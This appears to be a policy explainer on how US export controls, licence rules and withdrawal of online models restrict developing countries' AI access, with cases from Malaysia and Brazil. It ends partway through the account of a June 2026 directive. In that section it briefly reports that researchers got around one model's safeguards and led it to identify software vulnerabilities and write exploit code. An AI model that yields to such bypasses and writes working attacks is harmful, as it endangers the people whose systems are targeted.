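# Sanctions, blockades and sabotage threats as means of restricting developing countries' access to AI

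## AI access and the states that control it

AI access means the ability to buy AI chips, rent computing power, use AI models online, or run a model's weights on one's own hardware. Most countries have it only because foreign companies sell it to them, and those companies must obey their own governments. A supplier state is one whose laws or companies can cut off other countries' AI access. In practice, the supplier states are the United States and, to a lesser extent, China.

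*Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, University of Surrey, 2026) recounts how the United States has used this position in stages. In October 2022 it tightened controls on sales of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China, and it later extended restrictions to countries that might pass the chips on. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration published the AI Diffusion Rule, which set terms for chip sales to nearly the whole world. The Trump administration rescinded the rule that May, before its main requirements took effect. In June 2026 the Commerce Department extended controls beyond hardware by requiring licences for foreigners to use two models made by the American developer Anthropic. A new US chip rule followed in November 2026.

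### The four layers of access

An AI model is essentially a large file of numbers, called weights, which a developer produces by training the model on data. Training a leading model takes tens of thousands of chips running for weeks or months. Running a finished model, called inference, takes far fewer chips. A country can buy access to this technology at four layers.

| Layer | Who can cut it off | How fast | What the user keeps |
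|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | The state with legal power over the chip's design or manufacture | From the next shipment | Chips already delivered |
| Rented computing | The data centre's operator, the operator's home state, the host state | Days or less | Whatever data and software the user has copied out |
| Models used online | The developer and its home state | Days or less | Past outputs |
| Model weights | Nobody, once the user has a copy; the developer can withhold the next version | Does not apply | The model itself |

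Refusing a chip licence harms the buyer gradually. *Silicon Borders*, a Cairo Review essay on the justice of these restrictions, points out that a supplier cannot take back chips it has already delivered. The buyer instead falls behind as its hardware ages and others install newer machines. It also has few alternative suppliers. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI hardware, estimates in *Geopolitics of AI* that Huawei, the leading Chinese chip designer, produces less than 4 per cent as much AI computing power as the American company Nvidia in 2026.

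More than one government can have jurisdiction over rented computing. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2025) explains that under international law a state may claim jurisdiction over what happens on its territory and over what its nationals, including companies, do abroad. A data centre in Kenya with an American operator can therefore fall under both Kenyan and American law. The US government has so far restricted rented computing less tightly than chips. Epoch AI notes that US export controls generally allow Chinese customers to rent computing power outside China, subject to restrictions on its use and screening against sanctions lists.

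Access to an online model is the easiest thing to withdraw, because the user never holds the model. After the June 2026 directive, even customers who reached Anthropic's models through other companies' cloud platforms lost access, according to Woodward and Rogoyski. The Cairo Review essay counts this layer as the most effective of the chokepoints, and the way online services work supports that judgement. The owner can switch the service off centrally, leaving users with no stock to draw on and nothing to smuggle, though they can still disguise their location.

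The developer of an open-weight model publishes its trained parameters, so anyone can download them and run the model on suitable hardware. No government can revoke a downloaded copy, but running it requires chips or a rented data centre, so a country that relies on open weights still depends on somebody for hardware. Woodward and Rogoyski also warn that governments could restrict the sites that distribute such models, and they advise countries to store the weights they have lawfully obtained and keep the capacity to run them.

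### Where the computing power is

The United States and China are commonly said to account for about ninety per cent of the world's AI computing power. *The Rise of Sovereign AI*, an index of national AI projects from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, puts that share of the computing power needed for frontier AI "in the United States and China". Woodward and Rogoyski cite the index but write that the two countries "control" ninety per cent, although the index's figure describes where the computing power is located, not who controls it.

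The CNAS footnote traces back to an Epoch AI estimate that, as of May 2025, clusters in the United States provided about three-quarters of the world's GPU cluster performance and those in China 15 per cent. (GPUs, or graphics processing units, are the most common type of AI chip.) The 90 per cent figure is the sum of these two rounded numbers. The underlying data are patchy, especially for China. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), the paper behind the estimate, reports that China's share rose to about 40 per cent in early 2022 and then fell to 15, but leaves open whether the rise was real or resulted from low data coverage. Federal Reserve staff (2026) treat the Chinese figures as lower bounds.

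The estimate is also old for this industry. Epoch AI finds that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. At that rate, roughly three-quarters of the AI computing power that existed in November 2026 reached buyers after the May 2025 snapshot.

Epoch AI's newer estimate, from October 2026, uses customs records and domestic production data instead of a list of known clusters. By this estimate, 72 per cent of AI computing power since 2022 ended up in the United States and about 10 per cent in China, including chips that China makes itself. The combined share is about 82 per cent, so "about four-fifths" is the better figure for location.

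According to Epoch AI, five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71 per cent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) puts Chinese companies' share at just over 5 per cent. That figure excludes smuggled chips and computing power that Chinese firms rent abroad. Smuggled chips might add about three percentage points, if Epoch AI's median estimate of the smuggling is right.

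If "control" means legal reach, the American share must be higher than the 72 per cent located in the United States. Richardson and colleagues catalogued 775 existing and planned data centre projects outside the United States, using data up to the third quarter of 2024. American companies operated 18 per cent of the projects, but these accounted for 48 per cent of total investment value. Among projects reported to involve AI, the American share of investment value was 56 per cent. Projects operated by Chinese companies accounted for 5 per cent of total value. These figures are rough because the researchers used investment as a stand-in for computing power and found no named operator for projects worth 36 per cent of the total.

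According to *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* from the UN's telecommunications agency (ITU), American and Chinese companies operate more than 90 per cent of the data centres that other organisations use for AI work, and more than 150 countries have no data centre of the kind needed to develop advanced AI.

Researchers at Oxford have tried to map where AI computing power is located by listing the big cloud companies' sites. Their 2024 census, which *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) summarises, found GPUs for rent in 30 countries. They sorted countries into a "Compute North" with chips fit for training, a "Compute South" with chips fit only for inference, and a "Compute Desert" with neither. A later census, described in ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty*, found 33 countries, of which 24 could support training. Brazil was the only one in South America and South Africa the only one in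 Africa. The rise from 30 to 33 may not mean that access spread, because the later census covered nine providers rather than six. Both censuses leave out small local providers, so a "desert" country may have a university cluster or a government machine.

But such machines are usually small. The University of Cape Town is building a shared facility for African researchers with an infrastructure grant of about $4.2 million, according to the CNAS index. Woodward and Rogoyski put the capital cost of a 100,000-GPU cluster, the normal size for frontier work in 2026, at $3 billion to $5 billion, around a thousand times the Cape Town grant.

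### Weaponized interdependence

In "Weaponized Interdependence", a 2019 article about financial messaging and the internet, the political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman explain when concentrated supply gives a government power over others. Global networks tend to grow around a few hubs because everyone gains from joining the network that others already use. A state with legal authority over a hub can watch the traffic that passes through it, which Farrell and Newman call the panopticon effect, or shut others out, which they call the chokepoint effect.

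AI fits this model unevenly. Companies that rent out computing or run AI models online can both observe their customers' use and end it, and Richardson and colleagues note that the United States and China both have laws that compel their companies to hand over data wherever it is stored. Chips are ordinary traded goods, so a supplier can refuse to ship them but usually learns little about how the buyer uses them. The developer of a downloaded model can neither observe its use nor end it. Woodward and Rogoyski add that the hub in AI is a handful of products and the cloud infrastructure behind them, whereas Farrell and Newman had true networks in mind. This probably makes leaving easier in principle, because a user can switch to a rival model without waiting for others to switch.

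A state that can cut off access to a technology always risks driving other countries to alternatives. The United States kept the ability to deny the GPS signal in a crisis, and Europe, Russia and China together spent tens of billions of dollars on their own systems. Woodward and Rogoyski conclude that the mere possibility of denial can drive even allies to duplicate a technology.

### From paperwork to force

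Measures that restrict access to AI range from refusing an export licence to using warships. Export controls, at the mild end, require a government licence before goods, software or technology can leave a country or change hands abroad. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, runs the American system. Export controls apply to particular items, whereas a sanction is a penalty on trade, finance or services that a government imposes on a state, company or person to change or punish conduct. The two overlap when a government refuses a chip licence to win a concession unrelated to chips.

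Companies that fear penalties may refuse business that the law allows. This over-compliance can cut off a country's access to AI even when no government intended it.

Sabotage is deliberate damage to AI hardware, software or supporting infrastructure, by cyber or physical means. It ranges in severity from code that corrupts a server to a missile fired at a power station. A blockade is the use of force to stop ships or aircraft from reaching or leaving a state's territory. It may destroy nothing if every captain obeys, yet the UN General Assembly's 1974 definition of aggression lists the blockade of ports or coasts alongside invasion and bombardment. The UN Charter likewise places the Security Council's measures without armed force, such as interrupting trade and communications, under Article 41, and blockade under Article 42 with other military operations. A state acting alone can generally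 decline to export its own goods, but it has no comparable freedom to close another state's ports.

Any of these measures can work as a threat. When a threat succeeds, the supplier loses little because it keeps its sales. Once the supplier carries out the threat, the target has already suffered the loss and has less reason to bargain, unless the supplier can credibly offer to restore what it took.

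In *Arms and Influence* (1966), the economist Thomas Schelling distinguished two uses of threats. Deterrence aims to keep a target from doing something, as when a state threatens to stop selling chips to a country if it resells them to China. Compellence aims to make the target act, or stop what it is already doing, as when a state threatens to revoke a country's licences unless it removes Chinese equipment by a set date. Schelling thought compellence was harder, because a deterred government can claim that it never intended the forbidden act, while a compelled one has to back down in public and by a deadline. Both also need assurance, the target's confidence that complying will end or prevent the punishment, because a government that expects to lose access whatever it does has no reason to comply.

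Of the four layers, online access suits compellence best, because a supplier can quickly end and restore it; foreign users regained the more widely used of the two Anthropic models within three weeks. A threat over chips concerns future growth, so it is better suited to long negotiations. A supplier of weights can threaten only to withhold its next model.

### The countries in between

In the context of AI supply, a non-aligned state is a developing country that belongs to neither leading AI bloc and wants to deal with both. These states overlap with, but are not the same as, the members of the Non-Aligned Movement, which began during the Cold War. India, Malaysia, Cuba and Sudan are members of the movement, while Brazil is only an observer.

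US law treats developing countries differently from one another. The AI Diffusion Rule gave eighteen close allies preferential access, barred nearly all sales to arms-embargoed countries, and capped imports of computing power for everyone else. Brazil, India and Malaysia were among the capped countries. Cuba and Sudan are on the US list of arms-embargoed countries, Country Group D:5, which also includes China and Russia. That list remained in effect after the rule ended.

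Bargaining positions vary even within the middle group. India has a market that suppliers want, and Epoch AI lists a planned one-gigawatt data centre there, which the conglomerate Reliance is to fill with Nvidia chips. Brazil has the only AI sites in South America that belong to large cloud providers. Malaysia is a trading hub, which exposes it to suspicion of smuggling. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China, a gap that Epoch AI considers consistent with large-scale smuggling. These countries all have much more to lose than Cuba, which has been under a US trade embargo since the 1960s. Threatening Cuba with further denial therefore has little effect, and offering it relief would have more.

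Dealing with both blocs is also rarer than governments' stated wishes suggest. Richardson and colleagues found American and Chinese data centre operators side by side in only five countries, among them Chile, Kenya and Saudi Arabia. Other countries, such as Ghana, Zambia and Bangladesh, had Chinese operators but no American ones. *An Open Door*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), another Washington think tank, warns that US controls aimed at China can hamper developing countries' own AI projects and push them towards Chinese suppliers. But Woodward and Rogoyski note that Beijing could also restrict future generations of the open-weight models that many countries now regard as insurance against Washington.

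### Why suppliers restrict access

The oldest reason for restricting access is that the buyer itself might put the technology to military use. In the 1980s the Pentagon opposed the sale of a supercomputer to India, which had a nuclear weapons programme and close ties to the Soviet Union. The Commerce Department eventually licensed a mid-powered Cray machine. Today the concern includes the use of AI in intelligence analysis, logistics, weapons design and cyber warfare.

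Countries with no military ambitions in AI most often face restrictions because of diversion, in which an approved buyer passes controlled goods to an unapproved one. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers moved the equivalent of 290,000 to 1.6 million Nvidia H100 chips into China through 2025. The median estimate, 660,000, would be roughly a third of China's total computing power. Even the low estimate is too large for a supplier to dismiss, and it gives the United States a reason to scrutinise buyers in third countries who have done nothing wrong.

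The newest reason for restricting access is what a model can do, regardless of who uses it. According to reports cited by Woodward and Rogoyski, the discovery of a way around a model's safeguards prompted the June 2026 directive, because it let users find unknown software vulnerabilities and write working attacks. This reason applies to users in any country, so the licence requirement covered every foreign person, including those from allied countries.

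The Cairo Review essay accepts national security as a legitimate concern but argues that it easily becomes a cover for protectionism or for leverage on other matters. One partial test is whether the supplier's demands fit its stated reason. A supplier worried about chips being diverted should be satisfied by inspections and proof of where the chips are. If it also demands that the buyer drop a Chinese telecoms contract, it needs another justification.

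## Chip licences as a means of pressure

A licence requirement lets officials in the supplier state approve, refuse, delay or set conditions on each sale. A buyer who will need more chips later therefore has a reason to keep those officials content. So does the buyer's government if the officials also consider its conduct when deciding. Since 19 November 2026, American officials have done this for the governments of Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where most buyers of advanced AI chips now need an American licence.

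### One shipment to Malaysia

Suppose a Malaysian-owned company with a data centre in Johor orders 100 servers, each with eight Nvidia H100 chips, from a manufacturer in Taiwan. Although the servers will never enter the United States, the seller must follow the Export Administration Regulations, which BIS administers.

The seller first classifies the goods. The US control list covers advanced chips under entry 3A090 and the computers that contain them under entry 4A090. Ordinary laptop and phone processors fall outside both. This is why Exame (2026), a Brazilian business magazine, describes the new requirement as an extra step in buying certain equipment rather than a general veto.

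The seller must also establish whether US law applies. According to Mondaq's *BIS Issues Sweeping Additional Restrictions On Semiconductors And Advanced Computing*, an item is subject to the regulations if it is of US origin, is shipped from the United States, is foreign-made but contains enough American content (generally 25 per cent, or 10 per cent for sanctioned destinations), or is the "direct product" of certain American technology.

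The last of these grounds, the foreign direct product rule, covers the servers from Taiwan. The United States uses it to claim authority over goods made wholly abroad, with no American parts, if the maker used an American design, design software or production equipment. Mondaq's *The Persistence Of (High Bandwidth) Memory* calls even the basic version "a pretty long reach for jurisdiction". For advanced chips the rule applies worldwide, and the chip remains under US jurisdiction even inside a foreign-made server, as National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains.

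That jurisdiction continues after delivery. The regulations also cover re-exports from Malaysia to other countries and transfers within Malaysia, so the Johor company may need American permission to sell the servers to a firm in Kuala Lumpur. BIS now treats a change of use as a transfer, even if the servers do not move. According to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), a client note from an American law firm, a data centre operator that starts using its chips for a prohibited purpose needs authorisation even if it had no part in importing them.

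Malaysia is one of the five countries where the destination alone triggers the licence requirement, so the seller must apply for a licence. If the buyer were the local branch of an American company, the seller could ship without one and report the sale afterwards. The seller must also find out who owns the Johor company and who will use the servers. Sales to a company with a Chinese parent, or to anyone on the Entity List (BIS's blacklist of foreign companies and people), need a licence in any country. If the Johor company plans to rent the servers to Chinese customers, a further control on data centres applies.

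BIS reviews the application case by case. Officials weigh the effect on US national security and foreign policy, along with two factors the Johor company can do nothing about: the effectiveness of Malaysia's own export controls and the country's coordination with BIS on enforcement.

The rules are clearer for buyers elsewhere. A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026), another law firm's analysis, describes a presumption of denial for nearly all sales to arms-embargoed countries and a presumption of approval for two other groups on BIS's lists, D:1 and D:4, which include Egypt and Saudi Arabia. On paper, a buyer in Riyadh therefore has a better chance of getting a licence than a buyer in Johor or São Paulo.

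BIS can attach conditions to a licence. In a January 2026 rule on chip sales to China and Macau, published in the Federal Register, it required the recipient to screen remote users and limited shipments of a product to half the volume sold for use in the United States. BIS could set similar terms in licences for chip sales to Malaysia or Brazil.

### How BIS measures computing power

Several of the American limits depend on total processing performance, or TPP. A chip's TPP is

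$$\text{TPP} = 2 \times \text{MacTOPS} \times b$$

MacTOPS is the chip's peak rate of multiply-accumulate operations, in trillions per second. Each of these operations multiplies two numbers and adds the result to a running total, and the formula includes a factor of 2 because the multiplication and the addition are counted separately. The variable *b* is the length in bits of the numbers being multiplied. If a chip can work at several bit lengths, the highest result is used.

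An H100 can perform about 989.5 trillion multiply-accumulate operations per second on 8-bit numbers, so its total processing performance (TPP) is 2 × 989.5 × 8 = 15,832. It runs half as fast on 16-bit numbers, which gives the same TPP. When the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) rewrote its chip controls in October 2023, it set a TPP of 4,800 as one of the thresholds for the strictest category. The H100's TPP is more than three times that threshold.

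The data-centre control in the November 2026 rule applies above 12,000,000 TPP, added up across chips. An H100 has a TPP of 15,832, so 758 of them, or 95 eight-chip servers, exceed the threshold. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) cites TechCrunch's figure of about 750. The 100 servers in Johor total 12,665,600 TPP, so their owner would need a licence to rent all of them to Chinese companies, but not if it kept six for local customers.

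The threshold is under one per cent of a 100,000-GPU frontier cluster. BIS set it in TPP rather than in numbers of chips, so fewer chips are needed to reach it as chips become more powerful. According to conversions in a second article, from the National Law Review (2026), 223 of Nvidia's newer B300 chips exceed it, or four of the company's standard 72-chip racks.

### The AI Diffusion Rule

In October 2023, BIS had already used the risk of smuggling through third countries as a reason to require licences. It extended restrictions aimed at China to Vietnam, Egypt, Saudi Arabia and several other states after observing Chinese entities obtain or use controlled goods through third countries, according to Mondaq's *US Government Revises Comprehensive Export Controls On Semiconductors And Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment* (2023).

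The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 would have turned these piecemeal lists into a worldwide three-tier system. All five countries that BIS singled out in November 2026 fell in the capped middle tier, between close allies and arms-embargoed countries.

The rule set a cumulative cap of 790 million TPP through 2027 for each middle-tier country. At 15,832 TPP per H100, that is about 49,900 H100s, which the Biden White House described as 50,000 advanced GPUs. A government could double the cap to 100,000 by signing an arrangement with Washington to align its export controls and technology security. Small orders, up to 26.9 million TPP per customer per year or roughly 1,700 H100s, did not count towards the cap. Data centre operators could also seek separate authorisation to import more.

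Unlike its successor, the Diffusion Rule let a government know in advance that aligning with the United States would earn it the right to import another 50,000 chips. The cap was still unpopular because it applied to countries that nobody had accused of wrongdoing.

Exporters had until 15 May 2025 to comply with most of the rule, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher export controls, new license exceptions aim to protect AI*. That month, BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule. The law firm Morrison Foerster's client alert *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) attributes the reversal partly to protests from industry and US partners.

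For the next eighteen months, companies disagreed about which older controls survived, because the Diffusion Rule had absorbed or restated some of them. In May 2026 BIS confirmed that companies with Chinese parents needed licences wherever they were located. According to Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026), Trump administration officials disputed that there had ever been a gap. BIS formally rescinded the Diffusion Rule in November 2026, along with its tiers, its caps and a control on exporting the weights of the most advanced models.

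The rescission left many developing countries with fewer restrictions than the Diffusion Rule would have imposed. The rule would have capped chip exports to India and Kenya, for instance, but neither country now faces a licence requirement based on destination.

### The November 2026 rule

The new rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) by the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), is an interim final rule, so it took effect on publication while BIS collects comments until 19 January 2027. Two of its controls matter most to buyers abroad.

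| | Five-country licence | Data-centre control |
|---|---|---|
| What triggers it | The chips are going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil | The data centre serves companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in Country Group D:5 or Macau |
| Where it applies | Those five countries | Every country except the United States |
| Volume threshold | None | More than 12,000,000 TPP supplied to such companies |
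| Main exemption | Recipients with a US headquarters or ultimate parent, with monthly reports | Systems that only recommend products or content, with a filing |
| Review | Case by case | Case by case |

The five-country licence has no volume threshold, so it can apply to a university that wants to buy a single server. The Diffusion Rule's small-order allowance would have permitted that purchase.

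American companies with data centres in the five countries do not need the licence if their suppliers report monthly to BIS. The reports list the parties and their ultimate parents, the destination and end users, and the product, its total processing performance (TPP), the quantity and the date. These reports and the checks on data centres' customers give the US government some of the ability to monitor the chip trade that Farrell and Newman call the panopticon effect.

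The exemption does not cover the data-centre control, which also applies to American operators abroad. To show that it does not know of a prohibited use, a chip seller must obtain evidence of how the data centre screens its own customers, including who owns or controls them. If the data centre refuses or cannot provide this evidence, BIS presumes that the seller knows of a prohibited use, unless the seller resolves the doubt before shipping.

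Operators cannot avoid the licence requirement by splitting work between sites, because BIS adds up the computing power of digitally linked data centres. A Chinese company also cannot avoid it simply by using an intermediary. For example, a data centre in Brazil that rents to a Brazilian start-up may need a licence if the start-up is training a model for a firm in Shanghai.

Data centres that already supplied significant computing power to such customers have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence or "face future export restrictions". The transition provision does not define "significant", but A&O Shearman reasonably expects it to include anything above the 12,000,000 TPP threshold.

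BIS's 2023 rules required licences for chips exported "for an entity" with headquarters in China. BIS now maintains that this phrase always covered exports to a data centre in another country if a Chinese company was to use more than half of its computing power. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) quotes BIS's advice that companies in violation "should submit a voluntary self disclosure". If an operator in Johor relied on Chinese tenants, years of apparently lawful trade may therefore count as an offence, and BIS can choose whether to pursue it.

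The claim is open to challenge. WilmerHale notes that BIS had told companies that providing computing capacity was not subject to its regulations, and that it had supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill to give it authority over remote access. Congress has not passed the bill. The control also does not cover chips installed in the United States, because they have not left the country. By the rule's terms, a Chinese company may therefore still rent computing capacity in Texas that it could not rent in Johor. That makes sense if the aim is to keep such customers where American authorities can watch them, but it also moves business from Malaysian data centres to American ones.

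Licensing rules also hinder developing countries that hope to design their own chips. Foundries (factories that make chips to other companies' designs) must presume that certain advanced chips are meant for data centres and therefore need licences. BIS has removed some ways of overcoming that presumption when the designer or its parent company is in one of the five countries or in country groups D:1, D:4 or D:5. In those cases, BIS must generally have approved or authorised the designer. A Brazilian chip company may thus need American approval before a factory in Taiwan will make its processors.

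### The arms-embargoed countries

Country Group D:5 is where the restrictions are harshest, and most of its members have no AI industry to speak of. The National Law Review article counts 22 countries. As of 2025 the group included:

- **Africa:** the Central African Republic, the Democratic Republic of Congo, Eritrea, Libya, Somalia, South Sudan, Sudan and Zimbabwe
- **Asia and the Middle East:** Afghanistan, China, Iran, Iraq, Lebanon, Myanmar, North Korea and Syria
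- **The Americas:** Cuba, Haiti, Nicaragua and Venezuela
- **Europe:** Belarus and Russia

The group's membership changes as Washington imposes and lifts embargoes. Roughly two-thirds of these countries are low-income or lower-middle-income by the World Bank's 2025 classes. Nine are low-income (Afghanistan, the Central African Republic, the Democratic Republic of Congo, Eritrea, North Korea, Somalia, South Sudan, Sudan and Syria), and about five more are lower-middle-income.

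A hospital in Port-au-Prince that wants an AI server faces a presumption of denial, for reasons unrelated to AI. The data-centre control is unlikely to affect it, because no hospital rents as many as 758 H100s. Small D:5 customers could still suffer indirectly. WilmerHale's description suggests that BIS adds together the computing power that all companies from D:5 countries receive at a data centre. An operator whose Chinese clients bring it close to that threshold would then have a reason to turn away a Sudanese one. An operator without such clients may decide that screening a Sudanese customer costs more than the contract brings in.

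### The threat to states that "tolerate evasion"

Export enforcement normally punishes companies and individuals, through fines, prosecutions and blacklisting. The Bureau of Industry and Security says in its summary of the November rule that it will also monitor for countries that "tolerate evasion" of the rule. Companies and individuals involved in evasion could be added to the Entity List and face temporary export bans. The countries themselves could face import restrictions, new licence requirements for advanced chips, and a lower status in the American export control system.

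This is hard to read as anything but a threat against states. Import restrictions would penalise a country's exporters, who may have no connection with AI or with whoever evaded the rule. The word "tolerate" also means that a government can incur the penalty by doing nothing. To avoid the penalty, the Malaysian or Brazilian authorities would have to look for breaches of an American regulation on their own territory.

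In Schelling's terms, the passage has the form of deterrence, because it sets out what governments must not permit. It works more like compellence for a country where smuggling is already under way, because the government has to start publicly inspecting warehouses and questioning companies.

New licence requirements are the most credible of these penalties, because the rule already lets the Secretary of Commerce add countries to the list of five after consulting either the Secretary of State or the president's national security adviser. The threat therefore also matters to countries such as India, Vietnam and Kenya. The five already need licences, so the serious step for them would be a downgrade, if it brought the presumption of denial that D:5 countries face. Import restrictions are less credible, because BIS promises only to "consider" them and does not identify the goods or the legal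 authority it would use.

This vagueness helps Washington because a government that does not know where the line is may stay well away from it, and BIS can overlook lapses by a useful partner. But it also weakens the assurance that compliance will avert penalties. The passage gives no test for tolerance, no deadline and no way for an accused government to clear itself, so Brazil could tighten its controls and still not know whether it had done enough. The Diffusion Rule's fixed reward for alignment created less of this uncertainty. Diario de Pernambuco's *EUA restringem exportação de chips de IA para o Brasil* (2026) listed the possible penalties for Brazilian readers on the day BIS released the rule.

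### The evidence of diversion

BIS justifies the five-country licence by the risk of diversion. It describes that risk as "higher-than-normal" in one part of the document and "unacceptable" in another, which are different standards.

There is plenty of outside evidence that the risk is real in Southeast Asia. The National Law Review article observes that after the United States tightened controls on China, Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became regular top-ten importers of AI chips, far above what the size of their economies would suggest. The mismatch between Chinese and Malaysian records of their server trade is further evidence. High imports alone prove little, however, because much of the demand came from data centres that kept their chips on site and rented computing power to Chinese companies, a practice most of the industry believed to be legal.

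The most prominent case concerns Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company and Nvidia customer. According to Tribuna do Paraná's *EUA impõem restrições à venda de chips avançados para o Brasil*, Bloomberg reported shortly before BIS released the rule that restricted chips bought by a company linked to an alleged Chinese agent had ended up in a data centre in China. The US government has since blacklisted several entities affiliated with Megaspeed and a Singapore subsidiary of China's Alibaba. UA.News' *Malaysia urges data centers to comply with US AI chip rules* reports that Malaysia is investigating Megaspeed's local unit and that the company denies the allegations.

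Queiroz (2026) finds in *EUA restringem venda de chips ao Brasil* that BIS names no Brazilian company and presents no evidence of diversion in Brazil. He concludes that the listing is preventive and does not establish wrongdoing.

The Brazilian Report's *Washington makes Brazil ask permission for AI chips* (2026) agrees that BIS never explains the choice and suggests that the most likely reason is a data centre under construction at the port of Pecém, in the north-eastern state of Ceará. Exame mentions the same site in connection with ByteDance, TikTok's Chinese owner, which is considering expanding its data centre operations in Brazil.

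This explanation is plausible but incomplete. ByteDance's use of a Brazilian data centre would be remote access by a Chinese company, not diversion, and the worldwide data-centre control already covers such access. The country licence would fill one gap. TikTok's video rankings might qualify for the exemption for recommender systems, but Exame points out that this exemption does not remove other licence requirements, so BIS would keep some control over the chips by listing Brazil. BIS has not given this as its reason, so it remains a guess.

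Igor Lucena, a Brazilian economist quoted by Tribuna do Paraná, sees the listing as a response to Brazil's regulation of large technology companies and to President Lula's criticism of Washington. If he is right, this matters a great deal, because the United States would be using licences to apply pressure in an unrelated dispute. But Lucena infers the motive, and BIS has not asked for any change to Brazil's technology laws in return for licences. He also calls the listing potentially one of the harshest sanctions the United States has ever imposed on Brazil, which is too strong for a measure that allows case-by-case approval.

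Queiroz's objection to the exemption for American companies is easier to substantiate. A Brazilian company that buys chips for a data centre in Brazil must wait for a licence, while an American rival building a similar one nearby need only ensure that its supplier reports the purchase. BIS can defend the difference because it can obtain records from American companies and punish them at home, but the Brazilian company is still at a disadvantage. The Brazilian government needs licences too. Its National Laboratory for Scientific Computing plans a project costing about one billion reais to expand computing power for AI, which may need thousands of advanced chips. Even with its budget and supplier in place, the project could still depend on the US government granting a licence.

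### First responses

Malaysia moved quickly to comply. AsiaOne's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026) reports that on 18 November the trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, told data centre operators to obey the new restrictions. The country has attracted nearly $100 billion of data centre investment since 2021. Malaysiakini's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, probes alleged re-exports* (2026) adds that the minister would seek clarification from Washington and then notify all 117 approved data centre projects of the requirements. He had seen no documents proving illegal re-exports.

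A day later the Malaysian government promised to look for illegal re-exports of AI chips. Alhadjri and Zain (2026) report in *Malaysia to review AI chip shipments for illegal re-exports, says deputy minister* that customs and other enforcement agencies would help examine shipments. The government had also told data centres they would have to disclose chip imports.

On 25 November Malaysia's second finance minister, Amir Hamzah Azizan, told Bloomberg TV, "We will comply," according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia talks with US on AI chip curbs, tightens controls*. Malaysia disputed that one of three newly blacklisted companies was Malaysian, but it promised to tell data centre operators not to host or serve any of them.

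Compliance looks fairly cheap for Malaysia as a whole. Amir said that the country's largest data centres are run mostly by Western companies, and the American ones qualify for the exemption. CIMB, a Malaysian bank, estimated that the restrictions would take 0.19 percentage points off GDP growth in 2027 in its worst case, which assumes that data centres are disrupted for six months and a quarter of the capacity under construction is postponed. Locally owned operators would bear a disproportionately large share of that loss.

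Brazilian officials told Folha de Pernambuco (*Governo Lula avalia contestar restrições dos EUA à venda de chips*) that the government might negotiate or contest the rule but had decided nothing, and that the rule had caused no great concern within the executive. They acknowledged that control over the supply of these chips gives Washington considerable influence. None of this coverage includes a response from the governments of Indonesia, Singapore or Thailand, so Malaysia's prompt compliance does not show how the whole region reacted.

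The five-country requirement was still in force at the start of December, but Malaysia was having difficulty enforcing it. The Straits Times' *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia chip buyer list to enforce curbs* reports that Johari told parliament on 1 December, "We do not even know who is importing these chips." He asked the United States for a list of the companies that import Nvidia's AI chips into Malaysia, so that Malaysian customs officers could check whether the chips were still there.

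## Withdrawing AI models and online services

A delivered chip works without its maker's help, but an online model runs on the servers of its developer or of a cloud company. The customer's software sends each request over the internet with a key that identifies the account. The servers check the key, run the model and send back the answer. The developer can withdraw the model by setting the servers to reject requests from one account, one country or everybody.

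Withdrawing an AI model or online service takes hours at most. On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop foreigners from using two of its models. The letter arrived at 5:21 pm Washington time, and Anthropic switched off both models late that day.

### How a provider refuses a customer

Providers usually check location first. When someone opens an account, the provider can compare the country of their phone number and internet address with a list of places it serves. When the customer pays, it can check the billing address and the country of the bank that issued the card. If the customer is a company, the provider can ask who owns it or consult company registers. A provider may also require identity documents before giving access to its most capable models, as OpenAI began to do for some developers in 2025.

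Many businesses rent models through Amazon, Google or Microsoft instead of dealing with the developer. These cloud companies group their data centres into regions and can offer a model in some regions but not others.

Most of these checks show where a customer is, who pays or who owns the company, but not the user's citizenship. An Indian engineer living in London probably has a British phone number, bank card and employer. Because citizenship was hard to check, an American ban on foreign users led to a shutdown for all users.

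### The directive of 12 June 2026

On 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share the same underlying model. Fable 5 went on general release with filters that block requests for help with hacking. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to partners in Project Glasswing, a programme that provides its strongest models to trusted organisations for cyber defence. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the government then learned of a report by Amazon researchers who had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. They had prompted the model to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one.

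On 12 June the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, wrote to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) quotes the central passage, which required Anthropic to get a licence before providing either model to "any destination worldwide" or to any foreign person. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties for non-compliance. Because US export rules treat anyone who is neither a citizen nor a lawful resident as foreign, the requirement also covered some of Anthropic's own employees in the United States.

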